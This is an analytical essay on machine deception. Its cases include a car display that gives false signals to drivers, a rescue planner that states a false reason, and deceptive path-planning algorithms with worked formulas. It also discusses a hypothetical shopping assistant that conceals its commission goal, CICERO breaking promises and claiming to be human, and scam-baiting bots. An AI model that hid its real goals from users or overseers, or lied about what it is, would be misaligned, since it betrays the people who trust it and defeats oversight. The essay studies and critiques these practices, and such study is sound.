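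But the false signal helps him only because he underestimates the danger of a narrow gap. If he had valued gentle braking correctly, at 2, he would have braked hard after a truthful signal too. The false signal is also risky, because an impatient driver who expected 4 from turning would trust the display and turn into the path of the car.

If a car will do the same thing whatever its driver believes, a false belief about it cannot improve the choice of a driver who judges his own interests correctly. Anyone who wants to mislead him for his own good must therefore assume that he judges them badly, or that there is no time to tell him the truth.

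### What the drivers did

Liu and colleagues also tested 24 licensed drivers, aged 21 to 27, in a virtual-reality simulator. Each driver turned left across the path of an automated car under three conditions: with no display, with a display that was always truthful, and with one that followed the game model and could show false information. The researchers warned half of the drivers beforehand that the display might give false information. The drivers then rated their trust in each display from 0 to 10.

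| Average trust | Truthful display | Display that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers without a warning | 8.25 | 8.08 |
| Drivers with a warning | 5.17 | 4.58 |

The warning lowered trust by about three points or more, even when the display was truthful. Whether the display could be false made much less difference, and with only 12 drivers in each group, such small differences may be due to chance. Liu and colleagues infer that people are unlikely to notice when the display deceives them.

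Among drivers who received no warning, the average gap was 2.80 seconds with no display, 3.27 with the truthful one and 3.40 with the one that could be false. The truthful display was therefore enough to produce most of the improvement. The researchers emphasise six of these drivers, whose average gap grew from 2.92 seconds with the truthful display to 3.59 with the one that could be false. If every driver counts equally in the averages, the gap for the other six must have shrunk from about 3.6 to 3.2 seconds.

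The two vehicles took longer to clear the junction when the driver had received a warning, and with warned drivers they were slower with a display than without one. However, when the display was truthful, warned drivers left a larger gap than unwarned drivers, perhaps because they relied on the display less and took more care.

Liu and colleagues present the study as a theoretical exploration and do not advocate deception. They conclude that the car should disclose its intention early and truthfully.

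### A planner that gives a false reason

In *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2019) imagine a robot and a human searching a building for victims after an earthquake. The human's map predates the earthquake, but the robot knows where rubble has fallen. The human sees the robot taking a long route and asks why it does not take the direct one through the door on the left.

To answer, the robot's planner compares its own model of the building with an estimate of the human's. It looks for changes to the human's model that would make the robot's plan seem best to the human too, a process called model reconciliation. Normally it may use only changes that are true according to its own model. Here it would have to list every pile of rubble, because mentioning only one would not explain the detour.

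If a programmer removes that restriction, the planner can also consider false changes. It may then find that a single false statement, that the door on the left is blocked, explains the whole plan. When the radio link is poor, a short explanation leaves the team more time to search. A planner programmed to favor short explanations can produce this lie without any malicious goal.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati also consider the true but incomplete explanation that the left and right blocks are not connected in the upper part of the map. This explanation is about as short as the lie. The planner did not reason in these terms, so the explanation may mislead the human about how the planner reached its plan, but not about the building.

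Two of their other examples go further. In one, a team member falsely reports that an area has already been searched, so that a colleague goes elsewhere. In the other, he blocks the colleague's path, forcing her to take a longer route and unlock a door he needs.

In the study, 147 online participants judged these cases. One group imagined misleading a human teammate, another judged a robot that misled a human, and a third imagined misleading a robot. *Algorithms for the Greater Good!* is an earlier version of the same paper.

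Participants were split over the false report of a searched area. They were more favourable to the false explanation, but when they learned that a replay of the mission would probably reveal the lie to the teammate, only those who imagined lying to a robot still approved. The true but incomplete explanation was much more popular. Just 15% of those with a human teammate opposed it, and support was about ten percentage points higher when a robot gave the explanation.

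Participants were told that the untrue information improved the team's performance or explained the plan more effectively, so they were judging lies whose benefit was certain. Many still would not defend a lie that the teammate would discover after the mission, even though the discovery would not change what the lie had achieved. Mutual benefit therefore cannot have been all that mattered to them.

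### Who judges the benefit

In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) apply a similar argument to the design of everyday technology. They define benevolent deception as deception "aimed at benefitting the user as well as the developer", and complain that researchers have tried to eliminate malicious deception while ignoring the positive uses of deception.

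Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes one of their examples, from the first electronic telephone networks. In the 1960s, the switching equipment sometimes misdialled. Engineers let the call go through to the wrong number because they thought this less obtrusive than an error message. Most callers assumed the mistake was their own, hung up and dialled again.

The telephone company kept its reputation for reliability, and the caller avoided a confusing message. But he also blamed himself for the company's fault, and a stranger had to answer a pointless call. Whether this was a mutual benefit depends on who judges it, and in this case the engineers did.

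Isaac and Bridewell's view that an important enough goal can justify deception faces the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which goals are important. At the junction, the software seeks the highest total payoff for the two vehicles, even if one of them loses. Liu and colleagues found 47 encounters in which a truthful signal could raise the total. Both sides gained in only four, and in the other 43 one side lost so that the other could gain more. Those signals were honest, but the software uses the same total to choose the order of passing when it deceives. A driver might accept a small loss for a stranger's safety, but it would be wrong to tell him that he had benefited.

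The deceiver can also be wrong about what will happen. The model was 83.3% accurate, so it mispredicted about one encounter in six. A car that shows it will yield and then drives on is safe only if the driver waits, so this error rate would be far too high on a real road.

The rescue planner might predict its teammate's immediate reaction correctly and still harm her later. If she believes the door on the left is blocked, she might not search the room behind it or try the door when she needs a way out. The planner would have to keep track of her false belief and correct it in time. The true but incomplete explanation avoids this problem, so it is hard to see why a team would need the lie.

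### What happens once people expect false signals

The case for deceiving drivers depends on their believing the display. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might stop believing it if the practice became widely known. It probably would, since millions of people would see the displays and investigators would examine the software after accidents.

A driver who knows that some signals are false but cannot tell which ones has reason to discount them all, including those from manufacturers whose cars never deceive anyone. In the simulator, the warning reduced trust in a display that was always accurate. One manufacturer's deception would give its cars slightly safer gaps at a few junctions, but it would reduce trust in every manufacturer's signals.

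Chakraborti and Kambhampati compare this with placebos, which work only while patients trust their doctors and may stop working if people learn that doctors often prescribe them. Similarly, if members of a single rescue team learn from a replay that the planner invented a blocked door, they may pause to check its next warning, even one about a collapsing ceiling.

Deception does not always have this effect. *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, by Esposito, Rossi and Rossi, reviewed 16 experiments in which robots deceived the participants themselves. The results ranged from reduced trust to better engagement and performance. But a robot that misleads someone during an exercise is usually still useful afterward, whereas a car's display is useful only if people believe it.

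### Whether people can consent in advance

Asking a driver to agree to each false signal would reveal that it was false, so he could only agree beforehand to the practice as a whole.

Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me* discusses a writer who is always late and wants Google Maps to tell her to leave earlier than necessary. Adar points out that once she has asked for this, she knows the app is lying, though she may choose to pretend its advice is true. He thinks such a deception is probably more acceptable than one a company imposes because it has decided what kind of person she should be. Her consent is meaningful because she knows what the app will mislead her about and why.

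People can also consent by joining in a familiar routine. Turkish ice cream sellers tease customers by repeatedly offering a cone and pulling it away. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) describes a robot that imitates them, which the researchers tested with 91 participants. The customer can see it is a performance and always gets the ice cream in the end. Even so, the study found negative as well as positive effects on participants' experience.

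A rescue team could agree during training that its planner may simplify its reasons when communication is poor, but may not say anything false about exits or searched areas. The team could also require a replay after every mission. Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what such an agreement would look like and how courts would treat it if a mission went wrong. They cite *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a British case that a surgeon lost because he had not told his patient about a 1–2% risk of paralysis. She did not have to prove that she would have refused the operation had she known. By analogy, a rescuer who agrees to "simplified explanations" has not accepted a small risk that one of them will keep her from the nearest exit.

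The driver at the junction has not agreed to be misled. He does not own the automated car and may never have seen one. A government could announce that displays sometimes mislead people for safety reasons, but nobody could opt out without giving up driving. Cyclists and visitors from abroad might not hear about the announcement.

The nearest thing to evidence about such an announcement is the discouraging response of the drivers who were warned in the simulator. However, Liu and colleagues report telling these drivers only that the information might be false. Drivers might keep more of their trust if they knew that false signals were rare and meant to prevent collisions. Researchers could test this by giving a third group that explanation.

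### The five questions for the driver and the rescuer

Both deceptions mislead competent adults who know that they are dealing with a machine, and the driver is not a user of the car. Principle 4 therefore has little bearing on either deception, unless "vulnerable" includes anyone who has two seconds to respond to a signal and cannot check it.

The false arrow is hidden-state deception in Danaher's terms, because it conceals what the car is about to do. The false explanation is external-state deception, because it concerns a door. Unlike a wrong number or an early arrival, either falsehood could kill someone if the machine has misjudged the situation.

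The deception is supposed to benefit both parties. Drivers gain a fraction of a second on average, and some may be worse off. The rescuer gains time, but a short true explanation could save her almost as much.

She can consent in advance if her team sets clear limits and she is free to refuse. The driver cannot realistically do so.

He will see that the car did not yield, but he cannot tell whether the signal was a deliberate deception, a fault or a change of plan. The rescuer can try the door or watch the replay, but by then she may have left someone behind the door.

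## A planner that hides its destination from an opponent

A commander has to move troops through territory that an enemy is watching. If their route reveals where they are going, the enemy can get there first and ambush them. The car at the junction and the rescue planner misled people to help them, but the commander wants the enemy to guess the wrong destination and be worse off for it.

Someone can hide a destination from an opponent without sending a false message, by taking a route that fits several destinations for as long as possible. Researchers have written programs that find such routes, and some of these researchers have defended their work by citing Principle 4.

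### How an observer infers a destination

Goal recognition is the task of inferring someone's goal from their actions. The observer starts with a list of possible goals and assumes that people take fairly direct routes to their goals. The most likely goal is then the one that best explains the path so far.

Masters and Sardina (2017), in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, imagine a convoy that is taking an important person to one of five destinations. An observer plans to send an assassin as soon as he knows which. For each destination he can calculate a cost difference:

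cost difference = cheapest cost from the convoy's present position − cheapest cost from its starting point

Suppose the station and the airport were both 10 km away at the start, and the convoy is now 4 km from the station and 12 km from the airport. The cost differences are −6 for the station and +2 for the airport. The station has the lower figure, so the observer should judge it the more likely destination.

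The convoy's route to its present position does not affect this calculation. Around each destination there is therefore an area where that destination always looks most likely, and no route can deceive this observer inside it. The *last deceptive point*, as Masters and Sardina call it, is the last place on a route where another destination looks at least as likely as the real one. After this point the real destination looks most likely, so a good deceptive route puts the point as close to that destination as possible. Circling a false destination would deceive the observer for longer, but the convoy would be no closer to its real destination when he identified it.

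### How the ambiguity model chooses a route

Masters and Sardina's method needs a map with known costs. In 2021, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* extended the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. A *reward function* is the rule that sets those rewards, and it defines the program's goal. For the troops, it might award 100 points for reaching the destination and deduct one point for every step. A *Q-value* is the total reward the program can expect if it takes a particular action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

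The paper's ambiguity model uses several reward functions, one for the real destination and at least one for a decoy. It has Q-values for all of them and chooses each move in four steps.

1. For each candidate destination *i*, it adds up how far the moves so far have fallen short of the best moves available. The total is the Q-difference, where *s* is a position, *a* is the move made there and *a′* stands for any move possible there:

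   Δᵢ = Σ [Qᵢ(s, a) − max Qᵢ(s, a′)]

   The Q-difference is zero if every move was the best one for that destination, and negative otherwise.

2. It converts the Q-differences into the probabilities that an observer would give to the destinations. Here pᵢ is the prior, the probability of destination *i* before anyone has moved:

   Pᵢ = pᵢ exp(Δᵢ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(Δⱼ)

3. It discards moves that do not advance the real goal. For this it calculates the gain of each move, G = Q(s, a) − R, using the real reward function. R stands for the expected reward that the path has secured so far. Moves with a negative gain drop out.

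4. For each remaining move, it works out how uncertain the observer would be afterwards, and takes the move that leaves him most uncertain. The measure of uncertainty is entropy:

   H = −Σᵢ Pᵢ log₂ Pᵢ

   Entropy is zero when the observer is sure, and one bit when two destinations look equally likely.

These formulas differ from those in the 2021 paper in two ways. The paper puts the prior outside the fraction, so its probabilities need rescaling to add up to one. It also prints "arg min" where its text describes the highest entropy.

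To illustrate the model, suppose troops on a grid can move one cell north, east, south or west. Their real destination is three cells east and three cells north of the start, and a decoy is three cells west and three cells north. The enemy assigns both the same prior probability. Each destination is six steps away, so the best first move towards either has a Q-value of 100 − 6 = 94. A step in the wrong direction has a Q-value two points lower, because the troops must also step back.

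| First move | Q-value for the real goal | Q-value for the decoy | Q-differences | Observer's probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 94 | 94 | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit |
| East | 94 | 92 | 0 and −2 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.53 bits |
| South | 92 | 92 | −2 and −2 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1 bit |
| West | 92 | 94 | −2 and 0 | 0.12 and 0.88 | 0.53 bits |

For the move east, exp(0) is 1 and exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the real goal gets a probability of 1/1.135, or 0.88. The move north gives both goals equal Q-differences, so the entropy is a full bit and the planner goes north.

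South is just as ambiguous as north, but it takes the troops away from both destinations. Without the third step, the planner would have no reason to choose north over south. Marching west would leave the enemy 88% sure of the *wrong* place, which might suit the commander, but its entropy is only 0.53 bits, and the model selects for the enemy's uncertainty rather than for error. Bell and Whaley would call the model's approach dissimulation and a march west simulation.

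The troops take three steps north. A fourth would take them away from the real goal, so they have to turn east. The probability the enemy assigns to the real destination rises to 88% after the first step east and 98% after the second. The last deceptive point is the corner, three steps from the end. Masters and Sardina's theory shows that no route on this grid could stay deceptive any closer to the end, because the real goal always looks most likely once the troops are fewer than three steps away. The deception adds no distance, since going north and then east is one of the shortest routes.

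With more decoys, staying ambiguous usually lengthens the route. A planner that tries to keep four destinations equally likely may zigzag between them. The model therefore also drops decoys that have become implausible, to shorten the route.

### How well the route deceives

The 2021 researchers first tested the model against a naive goal-recognition program, which did not suspect deception. They scored each route by subtracting the real goal's probability from the likeliest decoy's and averaging the result along the path. An honest agent scored −0.24 and the ambiguity model −0.16, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). Both scores were negative, so on average the program still gave the real goal a higher probability than the likeliest decoy.

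The researchers also tried the irrationality model, which favours moves that make little sense for any destination. It hid the goal better, but when they weighted irrationality heavily, some routes became more than four times as long as the shortest one.

A real opponent expects deception, so the researchers also recruited 69 people online and warned them that the agent might be hiding its destination. The participants saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of various routes and estimated how likely each destination was. After a quarter of the route, they did little better than chance. With three possible destinations and three-quarters of the route visible, they were slightly more accurate about the ambiguity model than about the honest agent. The difference was under three percentage points, and the researchers attributed it to noise. The deception worked better with five destinations.

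The warning affected how people saw the honest agent too. Early on, they tended to think it was heading somewhere else, presumably because they mistook its direct route for a feint.

### Training a planner without a map

In the 2021 path-planning tests, the program calculated its Q-values from a known map. Lewis and Miller found in 2023 that the ambiguity model does badly when the program has to learn its Q-values by trial and error. The model trains a separate, honest learner for each destination, and each learner mostly explores the direct routes to its own destination. The deceptive route runs between these routes, through places the learners have hardly visited. The Q-values there are poor estimates, so the agent wanders and sometimes never arrives.

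The new version, the deceptive exploration ambiguity model, trains all the learners together. The deceptive policy chooses the moves during training, so the program practises on the kind of route it will later take, and every learner records every move. At first the program chooses partly at random, because early Q-values are unreliable. The new version did not hide the goal significantly better than the ambiguity model trained in the old way, but its finished routes were only 1.1 times as long as the shortest honest route, compared with 1.6 times for the older model.

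Lewis and Miller then tested the agents against an observer that acts on its guesses. In a game from earlier research, an agent has to deliver an asset to one of several places while a pirate guesses which place, heads there and tries to catch the agent. On the grid maps, the pirate caught the honest agent in 64.5% of trials and the new deceptive agent in 54.0%. An ambiguity model with perfect Q-values did almost as well as the new agent, at 57.1%. The badly trained ambiguity model was caught in 79.5% of trials, more often than the agent that didn't try to deceive.

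The improvement was smaller than Lewis and Miller had expected, and they found two reasons. Sometimes a detour made the pirate less sure of the real goal, but it remained his best guess, so he kept going the same way and the agent had wasted its steps. This often happened near the end, when he was already confident. In other cases the pirate believed a decoy was the goal, but the decoy lay on his way to the real one, so the mistake brought him closer. The planner could not avoid either problem because its calculations did not include the pirate's location.

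### Observers who intervene and observers who learn

The first of these failures shows that a change in the opponent's beliefs is worthless unless it changes what he does. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, build a planner on this idea. Two of them work at the US Army Research Laboratory. Their observer can block part of the map, and he chooses the blockage that he expects to cost the traveller most:

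choose the blockage *i* with the largest Σ b(G) × J(G, i)

Here b(G) is the opponent's probability that the traveller is heading for goal G, and J(G, i) is the cost of reaching G once blockage *i* is in place. One of the planners tries to steer the opponent towards the blockage that adds the least to the cost of reaching the real goal.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the troops are going east and the enemy can destroy one of two bridges. Destroying the west bridge would delay them by eight hours if they were going west, and destroying the east bridge would delay them by six hours if they were going east. Destroying the wrong bridge would cause no delay. If the enemy correctly thinks east is more likely, at 55%, he will still destroy the west bridge, because its expected delay is 0.45 × 8 = 3.6 hours, compared with 0.55 × 6 = 3.3 hours for the east bridge. A detour that lowered his estimate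 to 50% would therefore gain the commander nothing. If his estimate were 60%, however, he would destroy the east bridge, so a small deception could save six hours.

Suttle and colleagues compared their planners with older ones on two grid maps. The older methods sometimes did not try to deceive, or took detours towards destinations that the observer could not block. The new planners did best when the observer acted during the so-called critical deception window, when the observer's beliefs are still easy to change and a blockage would do real damage. This window ran from steps 1 to 5 on one map and from steps 19 to 30 on the other. Towards the end of the second window, however, an older ambiguity method did better than the new planners, and outside the windows the results were mixed. Tests on two small grids are weak evidence that the new planners are better in general.

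Some recent work has not followed them. The *Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (2026) can guide several agents at once and revises their routes as they travel, but it still assumes a passive observer who expects each agent to take the best path.

Repetition makes the commander's problem harder. An enemy who has watched ten columns march north and then turn east can predict the eleventh's route. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers forest rangers whose patrols could show poachers where the animals are. Poachers who watch long enough could use inverse reinforcement learning, which reconstructs a reward function from behaviour.

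Chirra and colleagues examined an older method that makes the agent's actions as random as possible while guaranteeing a minimum reward. They proved that an observer who knows how often the agent takes each action can recover a reward function that ranks every possible strategy in the same order as the real one. Roughly, this works because a randomised agent still takes the better actions more often. The proof does not cover the ambiguity model, which maximises the observer's uncertainty rather than the randomness of the agent's moves. But Chirra and colleagues argue that methods designed to hide the goal of a single journey also leak information over many journeys.

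They propose giving the agent an "anti-reward" for taking some poor routes, so that the observer will think these routes valuable. The rangers would spend part of their time in valleys with few animals, and the poachers would follow them there. The agent thus shows the observer something false instead of hiding the truth. In their tests, this protected the reward function better than earlier methods, even against observers who took possible deception into account. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study repeated journeys and an observer that can learn.

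### When people notice that something is wrong

A human guard may suspect an agent without knowing where it is going. In *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) showed 30 people videos of robots in a warehouse and a hospital, and of vehicles delivering chemicals. Viewers could mark an agent as suspicious or safe, and could stop it only after marking it as suspicious.

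| What the agent did | Marked suspicious | Average distance from a dangerous goal at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| Went straight to a harmless goal | 23% | 13.8 steps |
| Went straight to a dangerous goal | 91.7% | 14.7 steps |
| Kept a dangerous and a harmless goal about equally likely | 84.7% | 11.3 steps |
| Made random detours on the way to a dangerous goal | 88.4% | 11.6 steps |

Concealment rarely prevented suspicion, but it let the agents get about three steps closer to their destination before the opponent became suspicious. That could be enough for a saboteur or a raiding party to succeed.

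The researchers had told the viewers that some of the agents might be dangerous, so the viewers were wary. Every agent that hid its goal also had a dangerous one. The study therefore cannot show whether people would suspect a harmless agent that hid its goal, such as a delivery robot protecting a customer's privacy. If they would, ambiguous movement could be a poor way to protect privacy in a public place.

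### Lewis and Miller's ethical defence

Lewis and Miller end their paper with a short ethical statement that quotes the prohibition in Principle 4 and cites Danaher. They argue that deceiving people about the outside world is problematic because it distorts a reality that exists independently of the machine. They say that whether a machine may deceive people about its internal state depends on the motive. Their planner hides its reward function, an internal state, to protect privacy.

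Danaher's views support this argument less than the citation suggests. He sees no special problem with deception about the outside world. He worries most about hidden-state deception, which includes a planner concealing its goal. Lewis and Miller are right that motive matters to him, but his reason is that a hidden motive can be cause for alarm.

The line between internal and external is also hard to draw in the commander's case. An enemy who is wrong about the column's goal is therefore wrong about where the troops will be tomorrow morning, which is a fact about the outside world.

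Motive is a weak test, because a smuggler who hides his route from customs officers wants privacy as sincerely as the commander does. Technology and Society's *Ethics of Robotic Deception* asks whether even a good intention justifies giving a robot the capacity to deceive. That question applies here because the capacity remains when the software passes to somebody with other intentions. Sharkey and Sharkey's test, which looks at harm, does not settle the matter either. The deception saves lives if the troops escape an ambush, but it may lead to deaths if they arrive to attack a town, so one would have to judge the war before judging the deception.

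The commander owes the enemy no information about his destination, which the enemy would use to kill his troops. This is a better defence than the one Lewis and Miller offer. He breaks no promise and abuses no trust by withholding the information, and Danaher's charge of betrayal applies only where someone has a claim to the machine's loyalty. The law of war also permits many ruses.

It is doubtful whether the troops on the grid deceived the enemy at all. They took one of the shortest routes to their real destination and left him evenly undecided about where they were going, without giving him a false belief. Danaher's definition also requires deception to violate the victim's expectations, and an experienced enemy does not expect troops to reveal their destination. A feint to the west, or the rangers' patrols in empty valleys, would be a clearer case of deception.

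This defence covers only observers who are opponents, and other people can see the column too. An allied unit may misread the column's route and get in its way. If the enemy sets an ambush on the road to the decoy, the people who live along that road bear the risk. The difficulty is greater in an example from Chirra and colleagues, who suggest that police forces should keep private the values they assign to different parts of a city, which may reflect crime rates and wealth. Burglars have no right to this information, but residents watch the same patrols and have a strong claim to know if the police systematically favour rich districts. A method that hides the pattern from burglars will tend to hide it from residents too.

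### The same calculation against a user

The ambiguity model does not depend on who is watching, because its formulas contain positions, moves, rewards and an observer's probabilities, but no term for whether the observer is an enemy, a colleague or a customer.

Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments*, use one algorithm both to hide goals and to reveal them. In one of their examples, a robot can assemble either a chair or a table, and an observer can see only what kind of part it is holding. If the robot begins with the seat, the observer knows it is making a chair, but if it begins with the legs, which chairs and tables both have, he cannot tell. The planner hides its goal by looking for a sequence of actions that remains consistent with at least a chosen number of goals, and reveals it by looking for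 one consistent with at most a chosen number. The search is essentially the same, but the programmer changes the test that a plan must pass and the rule that guides the search. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) likewise describes hiding a goal as the inverse of making it legible.

A company could use this method to deceive its own customers instead of an enemy. A shopping assistant, for example, might have two candidate reward functions, one for finding the customer the best value and one, its real goal, for earning the company the highest commission. At first the assistant recommends products that score well on both, just as the troops march north. A recommendation that would reveal the real goal has lower entropy, so the assistant prefers a more ambiguous one if it can find one. The step that discards moves that lead away from the real goal keeps the assistant working towards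 the commission.

Lewis and Miller see part of this danger. They warn that malicious agents might use such methods to deceive vulnerable users, and they urge people who build on their research to consider the ethics first. But an assistant that deceives a customer wrongs her even if she is not vulnerable and the company is not malicious, because she trusted it to work for her. Lewis and Miller also list better human-computer interaction among the benefits of hiding a reward function. This suggests that they did not mean to confine the method to opponents, although their best argument for it depends on that limit.

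Any safeguard therefore has to come from the people who deploy the planner. They would have to decide who may count as an opponent and make sure that everyone else with a claim to know the real goal can learn it. The ambiguity model makes this technically easy, because somebody has to enter the real reward function before the planner can hide it. The commander, his superiors and the company can read that function, but the customer can read it only if the company lets her.

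### What the enemy could object to

The route misleads the enemy about where the column is going, and only the commander's side benefits. The enemy has not agreed to this particular deception, although he is trying to ambush the troops and would surely hide his own men. In the earlier cases, it counted against the deception that the person deceived could not discover the truth in time. The commander's planner is meant to delay that discovery, so a longer delay means it has worked better. The enemy has little ground for complaint, because nobody had promised to tell him where the troops were going.

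The shopper would have to give nearly the same answers. The assistant misleads her about its goal, for someone else's benefit and without her consent, and she may find out only after she has paid. Her complaint is much stronger than the enemy's because the assistant was supposed to work for her.

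## Opponents who can expect deception in games, fraud and war

The commander's defence for hiding his destination justifies silence, but not a false promise, a false name, or a white flag used to hide an ambush. People tell opponents lies of this kind too, and excuse them on grounds that depend on whether the opponent is a fellow player, a fraudster or an enemy soldier.

### A Diplomacy player that broke its word

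Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Before each turn the players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone moves at once. A player can rarely advance without another player's support, so good players have to win trust even though no agreement is binding.

In 2022 Meta presented CICERO, a program that plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports that CICERO played anonymously in 40 games of an online league between August and October of that year. Seven players share the points in each game, so equal players would get about 14% each. CICERO averaged 25.8% and its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and it won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

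CICERO combines a planner with a language model. The planner predicts the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses moves that should do well against the predicted ones. It then passes the language model an *intent*, which is the moves CICERO plans to make and the moves it will try to get the player it is messaging to make. The language model turns the intent into a message, such as a request for support in Bulgaria.

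The developers tried to make these messages honest. They labeled the training conversations with intents using a model trained only on exchanges in which the players did not seem to be lying. During play, they gave the language model the moves CICERO actually planned to make that turn. They concluded that they had reached human-level performance while keeping CICERO "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

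The developers limited this honesty because a truthful message may warn a neighbour that CICERO is about to attack. They added a filter that estimates how each message will change the other players' moves and discards messages that would make CICERO's own plan less valuable. A player who received only true statements from CICERO could still have been unaware of the attack. Bell and Whaley would call this concealment dissimulation.

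In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) also found broken promises in the game records. In one game CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another game CICERO, playing Austria, attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human player asked why, CICERO said it had expected Russia to attack first.

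Park and colleagues call the first case premeditated, because CICERO offered to protect England only after agreeing with Germany to betray it. CICERO's design makes this less certain. Only its messages about the current turn reflected the planner's moves. For later turns, a model that imitates human players supplied the intended moves, so a promise about the future did not have to match anything the planner had chosen. The planner also did not consider how a conversation might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. CICERO may therefore have acted as if it had planned the betrayal without any part of it having done so. Park and colleagues' definition of deception can still apply without such a plan, because it requires only that a system systematically produce false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth.

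They quote a developer's claim that CICERO would "never intentionally backstab" its allies, and their examples undermine it. But they do not report what proportion of its promises CICERO broke, so "largely honest" could still be true.

The broken promises do not seem to have wronged anyone. England's player knew that agreements were not binding, and he could have lied to France in return. Park and colleagues also describe Pluribus, a poker program that bluffed people into folding. People who play poker accept that others will bluff, much as Diplomacy players accept betrayal.

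### What the players did not know

A player who agrees to let opponents lie about their plans has not thereby agreed to play against a machine that passes for a person. webDiplomacy, the website that hosted the league, tells users that it takes part in AI research and that some types of game include AI players, but nobody told the participants that there was an AI in these particular games. The developers informed everyone after the experiment and asked for consent to publish the conversations, according to the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022).

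The developers wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as human, and they expected people to treat a known machine differently. In an earlier experiment using a version of the game without conversation, several players said they had tried to identify the program so that they could attack it. This is a good scientific reason for secrecy, but it also shows that the players had an interest in knowing, because they would have used the information.

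During one game, CICERO's servers failed for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A human player could have invented the same excuse without breaking the rules, but CICERO's excuse was a problem because it concealed that CICERO was an AI. Players know to doubt a promise about Belgium, but they had no similar reason to doubt that they were talking to a person. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, no message during the games suggested that anyone believed they were playing an AI, though one player voiced a suspicion about one of CICERO's accounts in a chat after a game.

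The harm was small, since the games lasted about two hours and the players learned the truth later. But because consent was sought only afterwards, players could withhold their conversations but not refuse the game. The organisers could have asked everyone who joined the league to accept that any game might include an unidentified AI. The test would have been nearly as fair, though players might have looked harder for the machine. Players would also have accepted the second deception in advance, as they had the first.

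### A voice bot that wastes fraudsters' time

Fraudsters have not agreed to any rules, and the people who deceive them do not claim otherwise. In November 2024 the British phone operator O2 launched Daisy, a voice bot that poses as a chatty grandmother to keep phone scammers talking. Its owner, Virgin Media O2, says that one AI model transcribes the caller's words, a language model with an added personality writes a reply, and a third model speaks it. No human takes part. Daisy talks about her knitting and family and gives out made-up bank details.

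Almost everything Daisy tells the caller is false, including the implied claim that she is human. Read literally, the commentary on Principle 4 would give the caller a right to find out what she is, but Daisy would be useless if he could do so.

Daisy, O2's AI granny, is meant to use up human callers' time, the part of a fraud that is hardest to automate. ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025) explains that fraudsters often dial masses of numbers by machine but use human callers only for the few people who seem likely to fall for the scam. O2 says Daisy has kept numerous fraudsters on the line for 40 minutes at a time. By January 2025 it had answered more than 1,000 scam calls and spent hundreds of hours on them, and some fraudsters had begun to recognise it.

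All of these figures come from O2, which also says that Daisy kept the callers away from real victims but does not estimate how many people it spared. O2 reports that 22% of Britons face an attempted fraud every week. That amounts to millions of attempts, so a thousand calls in about two months can have made little direct difference. Willison (2025) found it hard to tell whether Daisy was a lasting project or a marketing gimmick. Daisy may have been useful as publicity, since O2 used it to teach customers how such calls go.

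### Evaluations of scam-baiting by text

Similar systems that work in writing collect information as well as wasting scammers' time. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, studied a system that poses as a victim by email to obtain the details of *mule accounts*, the bank accounts through which scammers move stolen money. Banks can close these accounts once they know about them.

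Over five months the system started 2,638 conversations. Scammers replied in 1,285 of them and revealed account details in 466, or 17.7% of all the conversations. The paper's headline success rate of about 32% covers only conversations that got a reply. But 466 out of 1,285 is 36%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

A person approved every message before it went out. For 34 of the days, operators could also edit the language model's suggestions. Editing hardly changed how often scammers revealed an account, but those who did took an average of 3.8 days with editing and 8.9 days without it. Siadati works for a company called Cybera, and the system's administrators supplied the data under a confidentiality agreement, so outsiders would find these results hard to check.

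*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that targets slower frauds, in which a scammer spends weeks befriending someone before suggesting an investment. The system, CHATTERBOX, runs social media accounts for invented people, complete with artificial selfies, and waits for scammers to make contact. In seven weeks, 4,725 suspected scam accounts did so, and the system conversed with 568 of them. Excluding the shortest conversations, the average length was nearly eight days, and the longest conversation lasted 46. The language model cost about $2 a day at its busiest. Scammers also tested the invented people, asking for selfies in a fifth of the conversations and sometimes asking outright whether they were talking to a real person.

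Neither study measured whether fewer people lost money. A simulation in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this. Both the scammers and the scam-baiters are AI agents, and the scammer repeatedly updates its estimate of whether it is talking to a genuine victim. It may expose a mule account if it mistakes a bot for a victim, and it abandons somebody it could have robbed if it mistakes a victim for a bot. In the simulation, fraud stops being profitable once bots make up a large enough share of the scammer's contacts.

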